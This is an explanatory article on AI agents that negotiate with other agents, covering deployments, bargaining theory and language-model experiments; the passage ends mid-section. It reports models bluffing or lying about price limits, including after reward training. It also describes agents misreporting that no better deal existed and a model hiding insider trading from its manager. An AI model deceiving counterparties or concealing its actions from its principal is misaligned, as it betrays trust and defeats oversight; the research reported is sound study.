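# Agents that negotiate and trade with other agents, and the strategic behaviour this rewards

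## What it means for software agents to bargain and trade with each other

Automated negotiation is the use of software to make offers, answer them and close deals for people or firms. Computer scientists have worked on it since about 1980, mostly with programs that followed rigid rules in small test markets. Language models can instead haggle in ordinary sentences over almost anything, and companies now use them for real purchases. In a few of these purchases, the other party is also a program, working for a different owner who wants a different price.

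One such deal took place in November 2026. PhosAgro, a Russian fertiliser company, bought 100 tonnes of a chemical reagent from the Indian firm Pharcos for more than 30 million rupees (about $322,600), and programs negotiated for both companies. Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, describes the deal as a demonstration at a conference in the Moscow headquarters of Sber, Russia's largest bank. The deal ran on GigaNetwork, Sber's platform for such trades. *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, gives the bank's account of the steps. The buyer's program asks the supplier's program for an offer, and the two programs then settle the price, lot size and other delivery terms. Each company limits what its program may agree to. Bank identification and a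 digital signature let each side check which company it is dealing with.

PhosAgro and Pharcos are the *principals* in this deal, and each program is an *agent*. An agent chooses and carries out actions, such as offers and payments, towards a goal that its principal gave it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use the words in much the same way in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of such agents. They define a principal as anyone who deploys an agent, whether a shopper, a firm or a platform.

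The price came to roughly 300,000 rupees a tonne. Suppose, for illustration, that another supplier would have sold PhosAgro the reagent for 330,000, and that another customer would have paid Pharcos 270,000. Those alternatives are the two companies' *outside options*, what each gets if the talks fail (negotiators call the best one a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). They set the *reservation prices*, which are the most PhosAgro should pay (330,000) and the least Pharcos should accept (270,000). The gap of 60,000 rupees a tonne, or 6 million on the whole lot, is the *surplus*, the gain the deal creates.

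The price only determines how the two companies divide that gain. At 300,000 rupees, each company gets 3 million. At 320,000, Pharcos gets 5 million and PhosAgro 1 million, and the total stays the same. A better outside option changes the limits. If PhosAgro finds a rival supplier at 310,000, it will no longer pay 320,000, and the surplus shrinks to 4 million.

Each side also has *private information*, meaning something it knows and the other does not. Pharcos knows how pure its reagent is, and PhosAgro knows its limit. If Pharcos's agent could find out that limit, it could demand a price just below it and keep nearly all of the surplus.

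### What counts as an agent-to-agent market

In an agent-to-agent market, agents represent both buyers and sellers and deal with each other directly. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) imagine consumers with "assistant agents" and businesses with "service agents". Most of the AI shopping tools they surveyed in early 2025 instead clicked through websites designed for people, and such websites cannot make counter-offers. A caterer who cooks to order, for example, may have only a contact form online, so a shopping assistant can fill it in but must then wait for a human to reply.

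Machines can pay each other automatically without trade between agents. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, offers a feature called "pay-per-crawl" that lets a site's owner charge programs for reading its pages. The owner sets the charge and the software collects it, so no agent on the selling side chooses anything.

Agents that share a goal can also talk to each other at length without bargaining. Programs that divide up a single company's deliveries gain nothing by hiding their spare capacity from each other, but if they worked for rival hauliers, each would have a reason to hide it. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues made this distinction in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, about an early experiment at MIT, when they wrote that their agents had "diametrically opposing aims".

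### Four forms of dealing

What an agent can do to improve its principal's position depends on how the market arrives at a price.

| Form | How the price comes about | What a seller's agent chooses | What a buyer's agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party haggling | Offers go back and forth until one side accepts or leaves | Opening price, size and timing of concessions, what to disclose, when to walk away | The same |
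| Auction | Several parties compete under a fixed rule | As organiser: the format, the minimum price, whom to invite | As bidder: how much to bid, or when to drop out |
| Posted price | The seller names a price for all comers | The price, and when to change it | Whether, when, from whom and how much to buy |
| Continuous exchange | Orders arrive at any time, and a trade happens when a buyer's price meets a seller's | Lowest price, quantity, timing, when to cancel | Highest price, quantity, timing, when to cancel |

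In procurement the buyer usually runs the auction, so the roles in that row of the table are reversed. Suppose PhosAgro invites three suppliers whose reservation prices are 270,000, 290,000 and 310,000 rupees a tonne. If the price falls in open steps, the last rival drops out at 290,000 and the cheapest supplier wins at about that price. Each bidder only has to decide when to stop. With sealed bids, each supplier submits one price, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid. The cheapest supplier would then like to bid just under 290,000, but has to guess its closest rival's reservation price.

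When prices are posted, a buyer's agent can do little beyond comparing them. A seller's agent can do more, because it can watch rivals' prices and keep adjusting its own in response. On an exchange, timing matters as much as price. If a buyer's order at 300,000 is already waiting, it will be matched with the next seller willing to accept 295,000, and a buyer who offers the same price a moment later will miss that trade.

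Real markets mix these forms. A firm may use an auction to find its two cheapest suppliers and then haggle with both over delivery dates.

### From fixed protocols to ordinary language

Reid G. Smith introduced the Contract Net Protocol in 1980 as a way for computers on a network to distribute work. One program, the manager, announces a task. Other programs, the contractors, reply with a proposal or a refusal. The manager accepts the best proposal and rejects the rest, and the winner reports back when it has finished. Smith's example was a network of sensors in which all the programs worked toward the same goal, so a contractor had no reason to misstate what it could do.

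The design let contractors back out without penalty, so self-interested ones could gain by bidding for as many tasks as possible and completing only the most profitable. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed fixing this with an extension in which the parties agree in advance what a contractor must pay for breaking a commitment.

People handed real haggling to agents soon afterwards. On 30 October 1996 the MIT Media Laboratory gave 171 conference guests three objects each and 50 units of play money, and let them create agents to trade nine kinds of goods. The system, called Kasbah, asked each user for an opening price, a limit and one of three strategies for moving between them. An "anxious" seller's agent lowered its price in a straight line over the day. A "greedy" one held out and dropped steeply near the end, and a "cool-headed" one fell in between. One formula that fits the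 description by Chavez and colleagues is

p(t) = H − (H − L) × (t/T)^k

where H is the opening price, L the limit, T the length of the trading day and k equals 1, 2 or 3 for the anxious, cool-headed and greedy agent. With an opening price of 60 and a limit of 20, the three agents would be asking for 40, 50 and 55 at half-time. They had only two messages to send: a request for the other agent's current price, and a binding offer that the other could answer with yes or no.

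The guests created 625 agents, and 510 of those made a deal, helped by extra agents that the organisers added shortly before closing time to distribute the remaining goods. Patient agents got better prices, with anxious buyers paying about 45 on average for a mug and frugal ones (the buyers' version of greedy) about 25. Frugal agents would also be expected to close fewer deals, and for mugs they did, but for most other goods they closed the largest share of all. This is probably because the average user made 6.5 changes or deletions during the day, so the strategies seldom ran undisturbed. One guest spread a false rumour that everybody would get a free watch at the end, and the price of watches collapsed, recovering only after the correction went round.

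Competitions then gave researchers a way to compare strategies. In the Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, entrants' programs acted as travel agents and bid for flights, hotel rooms and event tickets in many auctions at once. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which followed in 2010, programs bargained in pairs over several issues before a deadline, without access to each other's preferences. In both contests, the organisers fixed the legal moves beforehand.

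A language model needs no such list. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) trial, models traded employees' belongings "without a prebaked negotiation protocol". One agent can propose later payment in return for a lower price, and the other can understand the offer, even if no designer foresaw that swap. But because a message can now contain anything, an agent can also lie about the condition of a camera, which it could not do in Kasbah, where an offer was just a number.

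Rothschild and colleagues call such exchanges *unscripted* and warn against confusing them with *unrestricted* ones. Two agents may be able to understand each other even when the companies that control them forbid them to talk. For instance, only users of Meta's own platforms could reach the service agents it launched for businesses in March 2025.

### What is in use in late 2026

In most commercial systems, an agent still negotiates with a person. The largest use is in procurement. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) lists Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as firms that run AI negotiators at scale and sign the resulting binding contracts with suppliers. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics centre MIT CTL, reports that Walmart lets its system settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently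 bought goods without human approval. The systems at Maersk and Vodafone are only semi-autonomous, and at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement.

How much these systems save is harder to say, because most of the figures come from the companies that sell them. Pactum, which supplies Walmart, advertises more than 50 large customers with "$55B of spend under management", but that is how much its customers buy, not how much they save. In Fortune (2021), one of Pactum's founders said a large customer gains 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each supplier deal. Even if that range is right, the alternative to using the software is often no negotiation at all, because Pactum aims at contracts too small to get much attention from a company's own negotiators. 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* summarises an investor interview in which Vladimir Keil, who runs a rival vendor called Lio, says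 that before agents, big companies hardly bothered to contest purchases under $50,000. Keil also says that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. Staff check Lio's proposals in every round at first, and customers raise the sums it may handle alone as they come to trust it.

Consumers can use agents too. CarEdge, an American company, sells one that haggles with car dealers by email and text from a throwaway address. 6abc's *AI agent helps negotiate car deals, saving buyers time and money* describes a sale in which the agent asked for a total price of $35,195 and settled at $35,800. The company told Fortune (2025) that users save more than $1,000 on average. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) reported newer company figures of more than 137,000 sessions and roughly $40 million saved, which the magazine's publisher calls unaudited and "directional".

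Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because forty million dollars over 137,000 sessions is about $290 a session. Both can be true if many sessions end without a sale or if one buyer opens several. Dealers did not reply to 32% of the agent's messages, so the $1,000 figure probably describes only the successful negotiations. CarEdge also reports that buyers who let the agent run four rounds or more save close to $3,000, against $1,300 for those who stop at two. Persistence may explain the difference, but it may also be that talks last longest where the dealer's first quote was most inflated.

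Sellers have had haggling software for longer. Nibble, a chatbot that bargains with shoppers on behalf of online stores, had more than 200 merchant customers when Fortune (2024) wrote about it.

Systems with agents on both sides are at an earlier stage. More than 2,000 companies use GigaCowork, Sber's tool for building agents, according to a report by the regional news agency Псковское агентство информации, *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки* (2026). These companies are only potential users of agent-to-agent dealing, because Sber announced the link that will let their agents trade with other firms' agents through GigaNetwork only in late November. The PhosAgro purchase shows that the platform can carry a real order between two willing partners at a time the bank chose.

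About a third of the perishable food grown in the United States goes through a spot market, where growers and buyers strike deals by telephone. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026) describes NegotiateAI, which four students developed for the trading platform iTradeNetwork to negotiate such deals. The system is ready but untried. Software first compares what a grower offers with what a buyer seeks on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. If they overlap, it opens a negotiation between their agents. Another program weighs the resulting deal against others still under discussion. A person gives the final approval, and the whole sequence takes 22 seconds.

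The students report agreement in more than 90% of trials, and results that compare favourably with those of human negotiators. But the trials were simulations, and the design removes hopeless cases before the talks start, which human brokers cannot do. A pilot with real suppliers and buyers is still to come.

Yossi Levi, founder of the trade outlet Car Dealership Guy, expects buyers' and dealers' agents to negotiate car sales with each other by 2029, according to Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026). CarEdge's business shows that buyers' agents already exist.

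### Why economists expect gains

The case for having agents on both sides of a deal starts with transaction costs, the costs of making the deal. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs do much to determine how firms and markets organise themselves. Shahidi and colleagues include in them the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring the other side's compliance, and they expect agents to do all of this at very low cost. Rothschild and colleagues emphasise communication. Their example is a woman who would be better off with a new tax preparer but stays with the old one because switching would mean explaining her finances from the beginning. An assistant agent that already has the details could send them to any number of preparers' agents and bring back the answers.

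Part of the saving is a real gain, and part only moves money from one party to another. A buyer might value a spare part at $100 and a seller might accept $80, but if finding each other and agreeing takes $30 of staff time, the $20 surplus doesn't cover the effort and the sale never happens. If the effort cost only $1, the sale would go ahead and leave the two $19 better off between them. By contrast, when a customer contests a $40,000 invoice it would have paid anyway and wins a 2% discount, $800 moves from the supplier to the customer, and the two together lose whatever they spent on haggling. The food market is closer to the first case, because faster deals would mean less spoiled food. Produce there keeps for two to three weeks, and telephone calls routinely use up half of that time.

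Shahidi and colleagues regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question, because the gains could be offset by new problems. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers facing agents that compare prices tirelessly have a reason to make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, although many economists had predicted that it would eliminate them. The effect of agents also depends heavily on who supplies them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that consumers bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent that the marketplace lends out, which is well suited to that marketplace but may steer its user towards whatever the marketplace prefers to sell. They are more cautious than one might expect in a field this close to the industry. One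 of the five researchers works for Amazon, and Rothschild and colleagues are at Microsoft.

People settle partly because they have other things to do. A software agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start talks in January 2026 about a holiday rental for the summer of 2027 and keep many such conversations going at once. A longer search should turn up better matches. But the landlord's agent can wait as easily as the tenant's, so impatience no longer pushes either of them to compromise on price.

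## Why bargaining rewards strategic behaviour

When both sides can wait, neither has to give way on price, and each gains if the other misjudges what it would accept. Economists build on this a short argument for expecting *strategic behaviour*, meaning conduct chosen for its effect on what others will do, such as asking for more than one would accept. The argument has four premises:

- the price divides a fixed surplus
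- each side's limit is private
- a party that misstates its limit can move the price its way
- principals instruct, train or choose their agents for the results they get

If all four premises hold, agents that hide or misstate their limits will do better than agents that don't, and principals will end up using more of them. Every premise has exceptions, and the last is the most doubtful for language models.

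A single sale is enough to test most of this strategic behaviour. If a seller will accept $40 or more for a used monitor and a buyer will pay up to $80, the surplus from the sale is $40.

### Dividing a surplus both sides can see

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what deal two ideal bargainers would agree on. He assumed that they are fully rational, equally skilled and completely informed about each other's preferences, and he set three conditions for the deal. There must be no other deal that both would prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen must not change their choice. The only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains.

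For the monitor, that product is (80 − p) × (p − 40), where p is the price. It is 300 at $50 or $70 and reaches its maximum of 400 at $60, where each side gains $20.

Nash did not model how the parties reach an agreement. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) had them take turns. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Delay leaves both parties worse off. In the best-known version, each party has a *discount factor*, the fraction of a gain's value that remains if it arrives one round later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar received in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

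Let the buyer propose first, and write db and ds for the buyer's and the seller's discount factors. Call x the share of the surplus that the buyer gets when it proposes, and y the share that the seller gets when it proposes. A seller who rejects can have y in the next round, which is worth ds × y today, so the buyer has to leave it exactly that much: x = 1 − ds × y. The same reasoning gives y = 1 − db × x. Putting the second equation into the first yields

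x = (1 − ds) / (1 − db × ds)

With both factors at 0.9, the buyer gets 52.6% of the $40, or $21.05, and the price is $58.95. The seller accepts at once. If it refused, it could get $21.05 of the $40 a round later, but that is worth only $18.95 today, which is what the buyer is offering. If the seller had made the first offer, the price would have been $61.05.

The advantage of going first fades as the parties become more patient. With both factors at 0.99, the price is $59.90, almost Nash's figure. Yildiz notes in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* that the two solutions are close for patient parties but differ in general. A difference in patience matters much more than going first. If the buyer's factor rises to 0.95 while the seller's stays at 0.9, the price drops to $52.41.

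Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each party a fixed sum. If a round costs the buyer $1 and the seller $2, a buyer who proposes first takes the entire surplus and pays $40. If the costs are reversed, the buyer keeps only $1 of the surplus and pays $79. A round of talks costs a software agent almost nothing, but in this version even a tiny difference in costs gives nearly all the surplus to the party whose costs are lower.

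A principal that delegates bargaining to an agent can choose how patient the agent acts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) separate the real cost of delay to the principal from the patience written into its agent's prompt. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between language models, and the patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus shares that their design could explain. Both agents in those tests knew both settings, but a real seller would have to infer the buyer's. A buyer whose true discount factor is 0.9 could therefore tell its agent to bargain as though it were 0.95, and would save $6.54 if the seller's agent were convinced. If the seller does the same, so that both agents act at 0.95, the price goes back up to $59.49 and neither side gains much.

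In many deals, the two sides can increase the surplus, which has been treated as fixed so far. Delivering the monitor a week later might save the seller $10 and inconvenience the buyer by only $4, which would raise the surplus to $46. Good negotiators look for such swaps, so bargaining is not purely a contest. But the price still has to divide the larger surplus, and each side now has one more thing to misstate. If both are honest, splitting the surplus equally means a price of $53. If the buyer pretends that the delay costs it $9, the same rule gives a price of $50.50. A skilled agent would both find the swap and exaggerate its cost.

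### What happens when limits are private

Nash's $60 depends on both limits being known. Suppose a marketplace asks each party for its limit and sets the price halfway between the two answers. If the seller truthfully reports $40, a buyer who reports $70 instead of $80 pays $55 instead of $60. Each dollar of understatement saves the buyer fifty cents, as long as the buyer's reported limit stays at or above the seller's. But if the seller reports $75, there is no deal, and each side loses the $20 it would have gained if both had been honest.

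Negotiators can sometimes estimate each other's limits. If the same monitor sells for $80 in a shop, the seller can guess what the buyer would pay, and a firm that has bought from the same supplier for years has revealed a good deal about its limit. Such information narrows the range in which a bluff is plausible but seldom eliminates it, because a limit also depends on things outsiders can't see, such as how urgently the buyer needs the goods or what another supplier has quoted in confidence.

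In the best-known model of this problem, the misstatement can work without anybody believing it. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a *double auction* between one buyer and one seller. Each submits a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Let each limit be equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, with each party knowing only its own. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the strategies for the most efficient equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone.) On this scale, a buyer with limit v and a seller with limit c offer

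bid = 2v/3 + 8.33

ask = 2c/3 + 25

The buyer of the monitor therefore bids $61.67, the seller asks $51.67, and they trade at $56.67.

The buyer gains more on average by bidding $61.67 than by bidding its true limit of $80. The sellers it might meet have asks spread evenly from $25 to $91.67. A bid of $80 would be enough for 82.5% of them, but the buyer would pay so much that its gain, averaged over all sellers, would be only $11.34. A bid of $61.67 is enough for just 55% of them but earns $15.13 on average. If every seller asked its true limit, the buyer's best bid would be even further below its own limit, at $53.33.

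Strategic behaviour can include deception but doesn't require it. In this equilibrium, each party knows the other's formula and could work out the other's limit from the offer, so neither is fooled. They still shade their offers, because offering their true limit would give money away. A bid of $61.67 isn't a lie either, since a bid is only a statement of what the buyer will pay in this round.

Shading prevents deals between pairs with less to gain. If the buyer's limit is $60 rather than $80, it bids $48.33 and the seller still asks $51.67, so they fail to trade even though a deal would have created $20. With these formulas, a sale happens only if the surplus is at least $25. Over all possible pairs, the traders realise about 84% of the possible gains, but 44% of the pairs who could have gained from a deal don't make one.

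*Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) describes two experiments with people in which individual buyers' bids and sellers' asks over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

The model, however, requires both parties to walk away if their offers fail to produce a deal, even when those offers reveal that one was possible. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that this happens in 7 of every 32 pairings. Real negotiators would resume talking. Two agents on a platform that ends the session after one round have less chance to do so, at least until their principals restart them.

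### Why better rules cannot remove the loss

It is natural to ask whether a cleverer procedure could get the remaining 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who care only about their average gain in money. Their limits are independent of each other, each can fall anywhere within its own range, and the two ranges overlap, so that neither party can be sure a deal makes sense. Under these assumptions, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions at once:

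- the parties trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and never when it is below
- each party does best by being honest if the other is honest
- no party, whatever its limit, expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside the deal has to put in money

The theorem covers haggling of any length and in any language because of the revelation principle. Once both parties to a bargaining procedure have settled into an equilibrium, a broker could replace the procedure by asking each party for its limit and then making exactly the offers that party would have made. Neither party gains by lying to the broker, because the broker already shades their offers for them. So if no such broker can be fully efficient, no form of haggling can be either.

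Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for a monitor and the seller would accept as little as $40. A broker could encourage honesty by charging the buyer only the seller's limit, $40, and paying the seller the buyer's limit, $80. Neither party's report then affects its own price, so neither has a reason to misstate it. But each party gains $40 from a deal that creates only $40 in total, and the broker has to find the other $40. If limits are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the broker can't recover this through entry fees, because a buyer whose limit is near $0 or a seller whose limit is near $100 expects almost no gain and would refuse to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula puts the smallest sufficient subsidy at $16.67 per pairing, which equals the average gain that trade between such pairs creates.

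The result depends on its assumptions. If everyone knows that sellers' limits lie below $50 and buyers' limits lie above it, a fixed price of $50 is efficient and gives neither side a reason to misstate its limit. In another exception, from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing then completes every worthwhile deal. Ausubel and colleagues add that efficient trade may be possible when the two limits tend to move together.

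Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, object to the treatment of money and show that two parties can trade efficiently despite their secrets if they dislike risk enough, or if gaining or losing money changes how much they want the goods. These conditions may well hold for a family selling its house. They are less likely to hold in procurement, where firms use negotiating agents most, because wins and losses average out for a large company whose agents settle thousands of small supply contracts.

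### Where honesty is the best strategy

In some markets, agents have no reason to misstate their limits. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the monitor were sold this way and the best rival bid were $60, the buyer would pay $60 whether it bid $61, $80 or $200.

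The buyer cannot gain by misstating its limit of $80, and it may lose. If it bids $65 and a rival bids $70, it loses a monitor it could have had for $70 and forgoes a gain of $10. If it bids $95 against a rival's $90, it wins, pays $90 and is $10 worse off than if it had not bid. A false bid makes no difference unless the highest rival bid falls between it and the buyer's limit. Bidding exactly $80 is therefore best whatever the rivals do. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give the reason: "a winning bidder can never affect the price it pays". In the double auction, by contrast, a successful buyer pays half of every extra dollar it bids.

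However, only the buyers become honest. The seller still chooses a minimum price, and if only one bidder turns up, the bidder pays that minimum. For a seller with a limit of $40 who faces one buyer with a limit anywhere from $0 to $100, the most profitable minimum is $70. A buyer with a limit of $80 then pays $70, and a buyer with a limit of $60 leaves. Vickrey recognised that making both sides honest would require a subsidy, two decades before Myerson and Satterthwaite proved their more general result.

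Ausubel and Milgrom call practical uses of the Vickrey auction "rare at best". When a sale covers several items, its price rule can raise very little revenue. In one of their examples, a bidder offers $2 billion for a pair of radio licences, while two others offer $2 billion each for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing. The same weakness lets one bidder profit by entering under two names.

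Competition also reduces the reward for misstating one's limit. Ausubel and colleagues report that in a market with m buyers and m sellers, the amount by which traders misstate their limits shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the resulting loss in proportion to 1/m². Ten times as many traders would thus mean about a tenth of the misstatement and a hundredth of the loss. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) find that strategic behaviour hardly affects efficiency even in small markets, under rules similar to the double auction's. Misstating a limit therefore moves the price most when two parties haggle over something unusual, and little when many traders deal in identical goods.

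### Whether software agents follow the incentives

The argument so far applies however an agent works inside, even if the buyer's agent doesn't understand equilibrium. The buyer's firm could try one prompt telling the agent to bid the true limit and another telling it to bid lower, compare the average gains of $11.34 and $15.13 over enough purchases, and keep the second. Training does much the same thing automatically, by making rewarded behaviour more likely.

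The main objection is that language models may not pursue the best result at all, because they learned from human text and developers then trained them to be helpful. Models sometimes accept deals at a loss or fail to walk away from hopeless talks, which Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, blame on training that rewards "fluency and agreeableness". In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better terms. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that an agent that knew the other side's limit usually got less of the surplus than its opponent, even though the opponent knew only a range.

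These findings make it hard to believe that an ordinary language model computes anything like Chatterjee and Samuelson's bid. They do less to weaken the argument that bargaining rewards strategic behaviour, because selection can favour agents that bid strategically even if they don't calculate the best bid. Some models also fail more often than others. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did.

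A principal may also select for the wrong result. When Bergemann and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on small models, the models closed more deals but got less out of them. The reward didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting. A company that judges its purchasing agent by the number of contracts signed would probably get an agent that is similarly eager to agree and easy to exploit. Agents will tend to become good at whatever their principals measure, so they will tend to bargain hard if that measure is profit.

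### Whose strategy it is, and where it comes from

An agent can behave strategically for its principal or against it. The buyer's agent acts for the buyer when it hides the $80 limit from the seller, and against the buyer when it stops looking after one offer and reports that no better price was available. These behaviours need different remedies because the seller needs protection from the first and the buyer from the second. An agent that pays $85 because it lost track of its limit also harms the buyer, but this is a mistake rather than strategic behaviour, since the agent didn't choose the price for its effect on anyone.

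The behaviour can also have different origins. It is *instructed* if someone told the agent to do it, *trained* if the agent learned it because the behaviour earned rewards, and *unprompted* if nobody asked for it or set out to reward results that it would improve.

| Origin | For the principal | Against the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | The buyer tells its agent to claim a budget of $60 | The marketplace that supplies the agent tells it to favour sellers who pay commission |
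| Trained | Rewards for low prices teach the agent to understate its limit | Rewards for closed deals teach the agent to pay $75 and call it the best available |
| Unprompted | Told only its limit, the agent claims it cannot go above $60 | Told only its limit, the agent gives up early and reports that the seller would not move |

These labels can be tried on an experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which pairs of language models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a price and a free-form message. In one negotiation, a seller running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one, which is a large bluff for such cheap goods. Each agent's prompt contained its role, the item, its own limit, what it knew of the other's limit, a short persona and the rules. Nothing in the prompt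 told the agent to bluff, though the persona gave it a mild motive. The published example describes a rice buyer who wants "a good deal" and a seller who wants a "modest profit".

This kind of dishonesty was common. A separate language model rated the honesty of the informed agents from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest). In negotiations where only one side knew both limits, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. A second judging model ranked the experiments almost identically but drew the line between misleading and lying in a different place, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also found that some models claimed outside options they didn't have, OpenAI's o4-mini most often.

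As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, the dollar bluff was unprompted in origin. The company may have trained the model on negotiation without saying so, and its training data certainly included many people's accounts of haggling. A second experiment gives a clearer example of trained bluffing. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rewarded it only for its own gain from each deal. When trained as a buyer that knew the seller's limit, it pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus (which would be $18 on the monitor), and its honesty score fell by 0.35. When trained as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. The trained buyer's price advantage almost vanished when the researchers blocked the messages, so the advantage came mostly from what it said. The trained seller relied on aggressive offers instead.

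How a principal can stop an agent from bluffing depends on where the bluff came from. The principal can delete the instruction if the agent was told to bluff, or change the reward if the agent learned to bluff in training. An unprompted bluff is harder to anticipate because reading the prompt and the reward would not reveal it, so the principal has to watch the agent negotiate.

It is less clear whether the Opus seller's bluff was loyal to its principal. The bluff was aimed at the buyer, so it seemed to serve the principal, but misleading the other side did not generally get the informed agents in these experiments a better price. The bluffs may have been strategic, or they may only have imitated how people haggle. One way to find out would be to test whether an agent stops bluffing once the other side already knows its limit. The researchers didn't rate honesty in negotiations where both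 limits were known, so their scores don't show whether this happens.

A bluff that saves money can still be disloyal. If the buyer has told its agent never to lie to suppliers, perhaps because it wants to deal with them again, an agent that lies to get a lower price has disobeyed the buyer. An agent's conduct can also be partly loyal and partly disloyal. In a 2024 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, a language model managing a simulated portfolio traded on an inside tip, which made money for its firm, and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

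## How language-model agents bargain, and what a stronger agent gains

Rational bargainers who know each other's patience should agree almost at once, and the more patient side should get most of the surplus. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 supply negotiations between language models and also calculated the equilibrium, so both predictions can be checked directly.

In the game, a retailer orders stock from a manufacturer. Each unit costs the manufacturer $30 to make, and the retailer can sell it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether its customers want about 80 units or about 40, and the manufacturer considers the two equally likely. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and can add a message to each offer. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

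The quantity determines how much surplus there is to divide. An extra unit costs $30 and would bring in $60, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order therefore equals average demand. An order of 80 units creates an expected surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high, and an order of 40 creates about $960 when it is low. (Both figures are below $30 a unit because some stock may go unsold.)

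Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the Qwen models). Each company's three ranged from an older, weaker model to its flagship. In the core experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model played both sides. The prompts gave the costs, prices and both sides' discount factors, but no advice on strategy.

In equilibrium, the two sides need 1.25 rounds on average. If the retailer moves first, it reveals its demand through the size of its order, and the manufacturer accepts. If the manufacturer moves first, it makes an offer that only a retailer with high demand would accept, and a retailer with low demand replies with a smaller order. The language models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average.

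The delay matters more when more of the surplus is lost with each extra round. At the discount factors in the prompts, only 66% of the surplus was left by the time the models agreed, against 96% in equilibrium. But software can complete an extra round in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. The undiscounted figure, 95.4%, is the better guide for a firm whose agents can negotiate for hours with no real loss.

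The models departed from the theory in their opening offers. Manufacturers' agents that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost halfway between 40 and 80. An order of 60 suits neither kind of retailer and would waste about $366 of surplus with either. The equilibrium offer would have sorted the two kinds in a single step, but the models found the right quantity by haggling.

They also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. When the manufacturer was much more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 against 0.4, the retailer should have received about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. With the factors reversed, the retailer should have received 91% but got 71%. Its share therefore rose by 31 percentage points instead of the predicted 78.

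### Agents that give too much away

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and software play the same trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, and found that poor bargaining can still produce a high total gain. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. Players take turns offering some chips of one colour for chips of another, and after nine proposals they keep whatever value they have gained.

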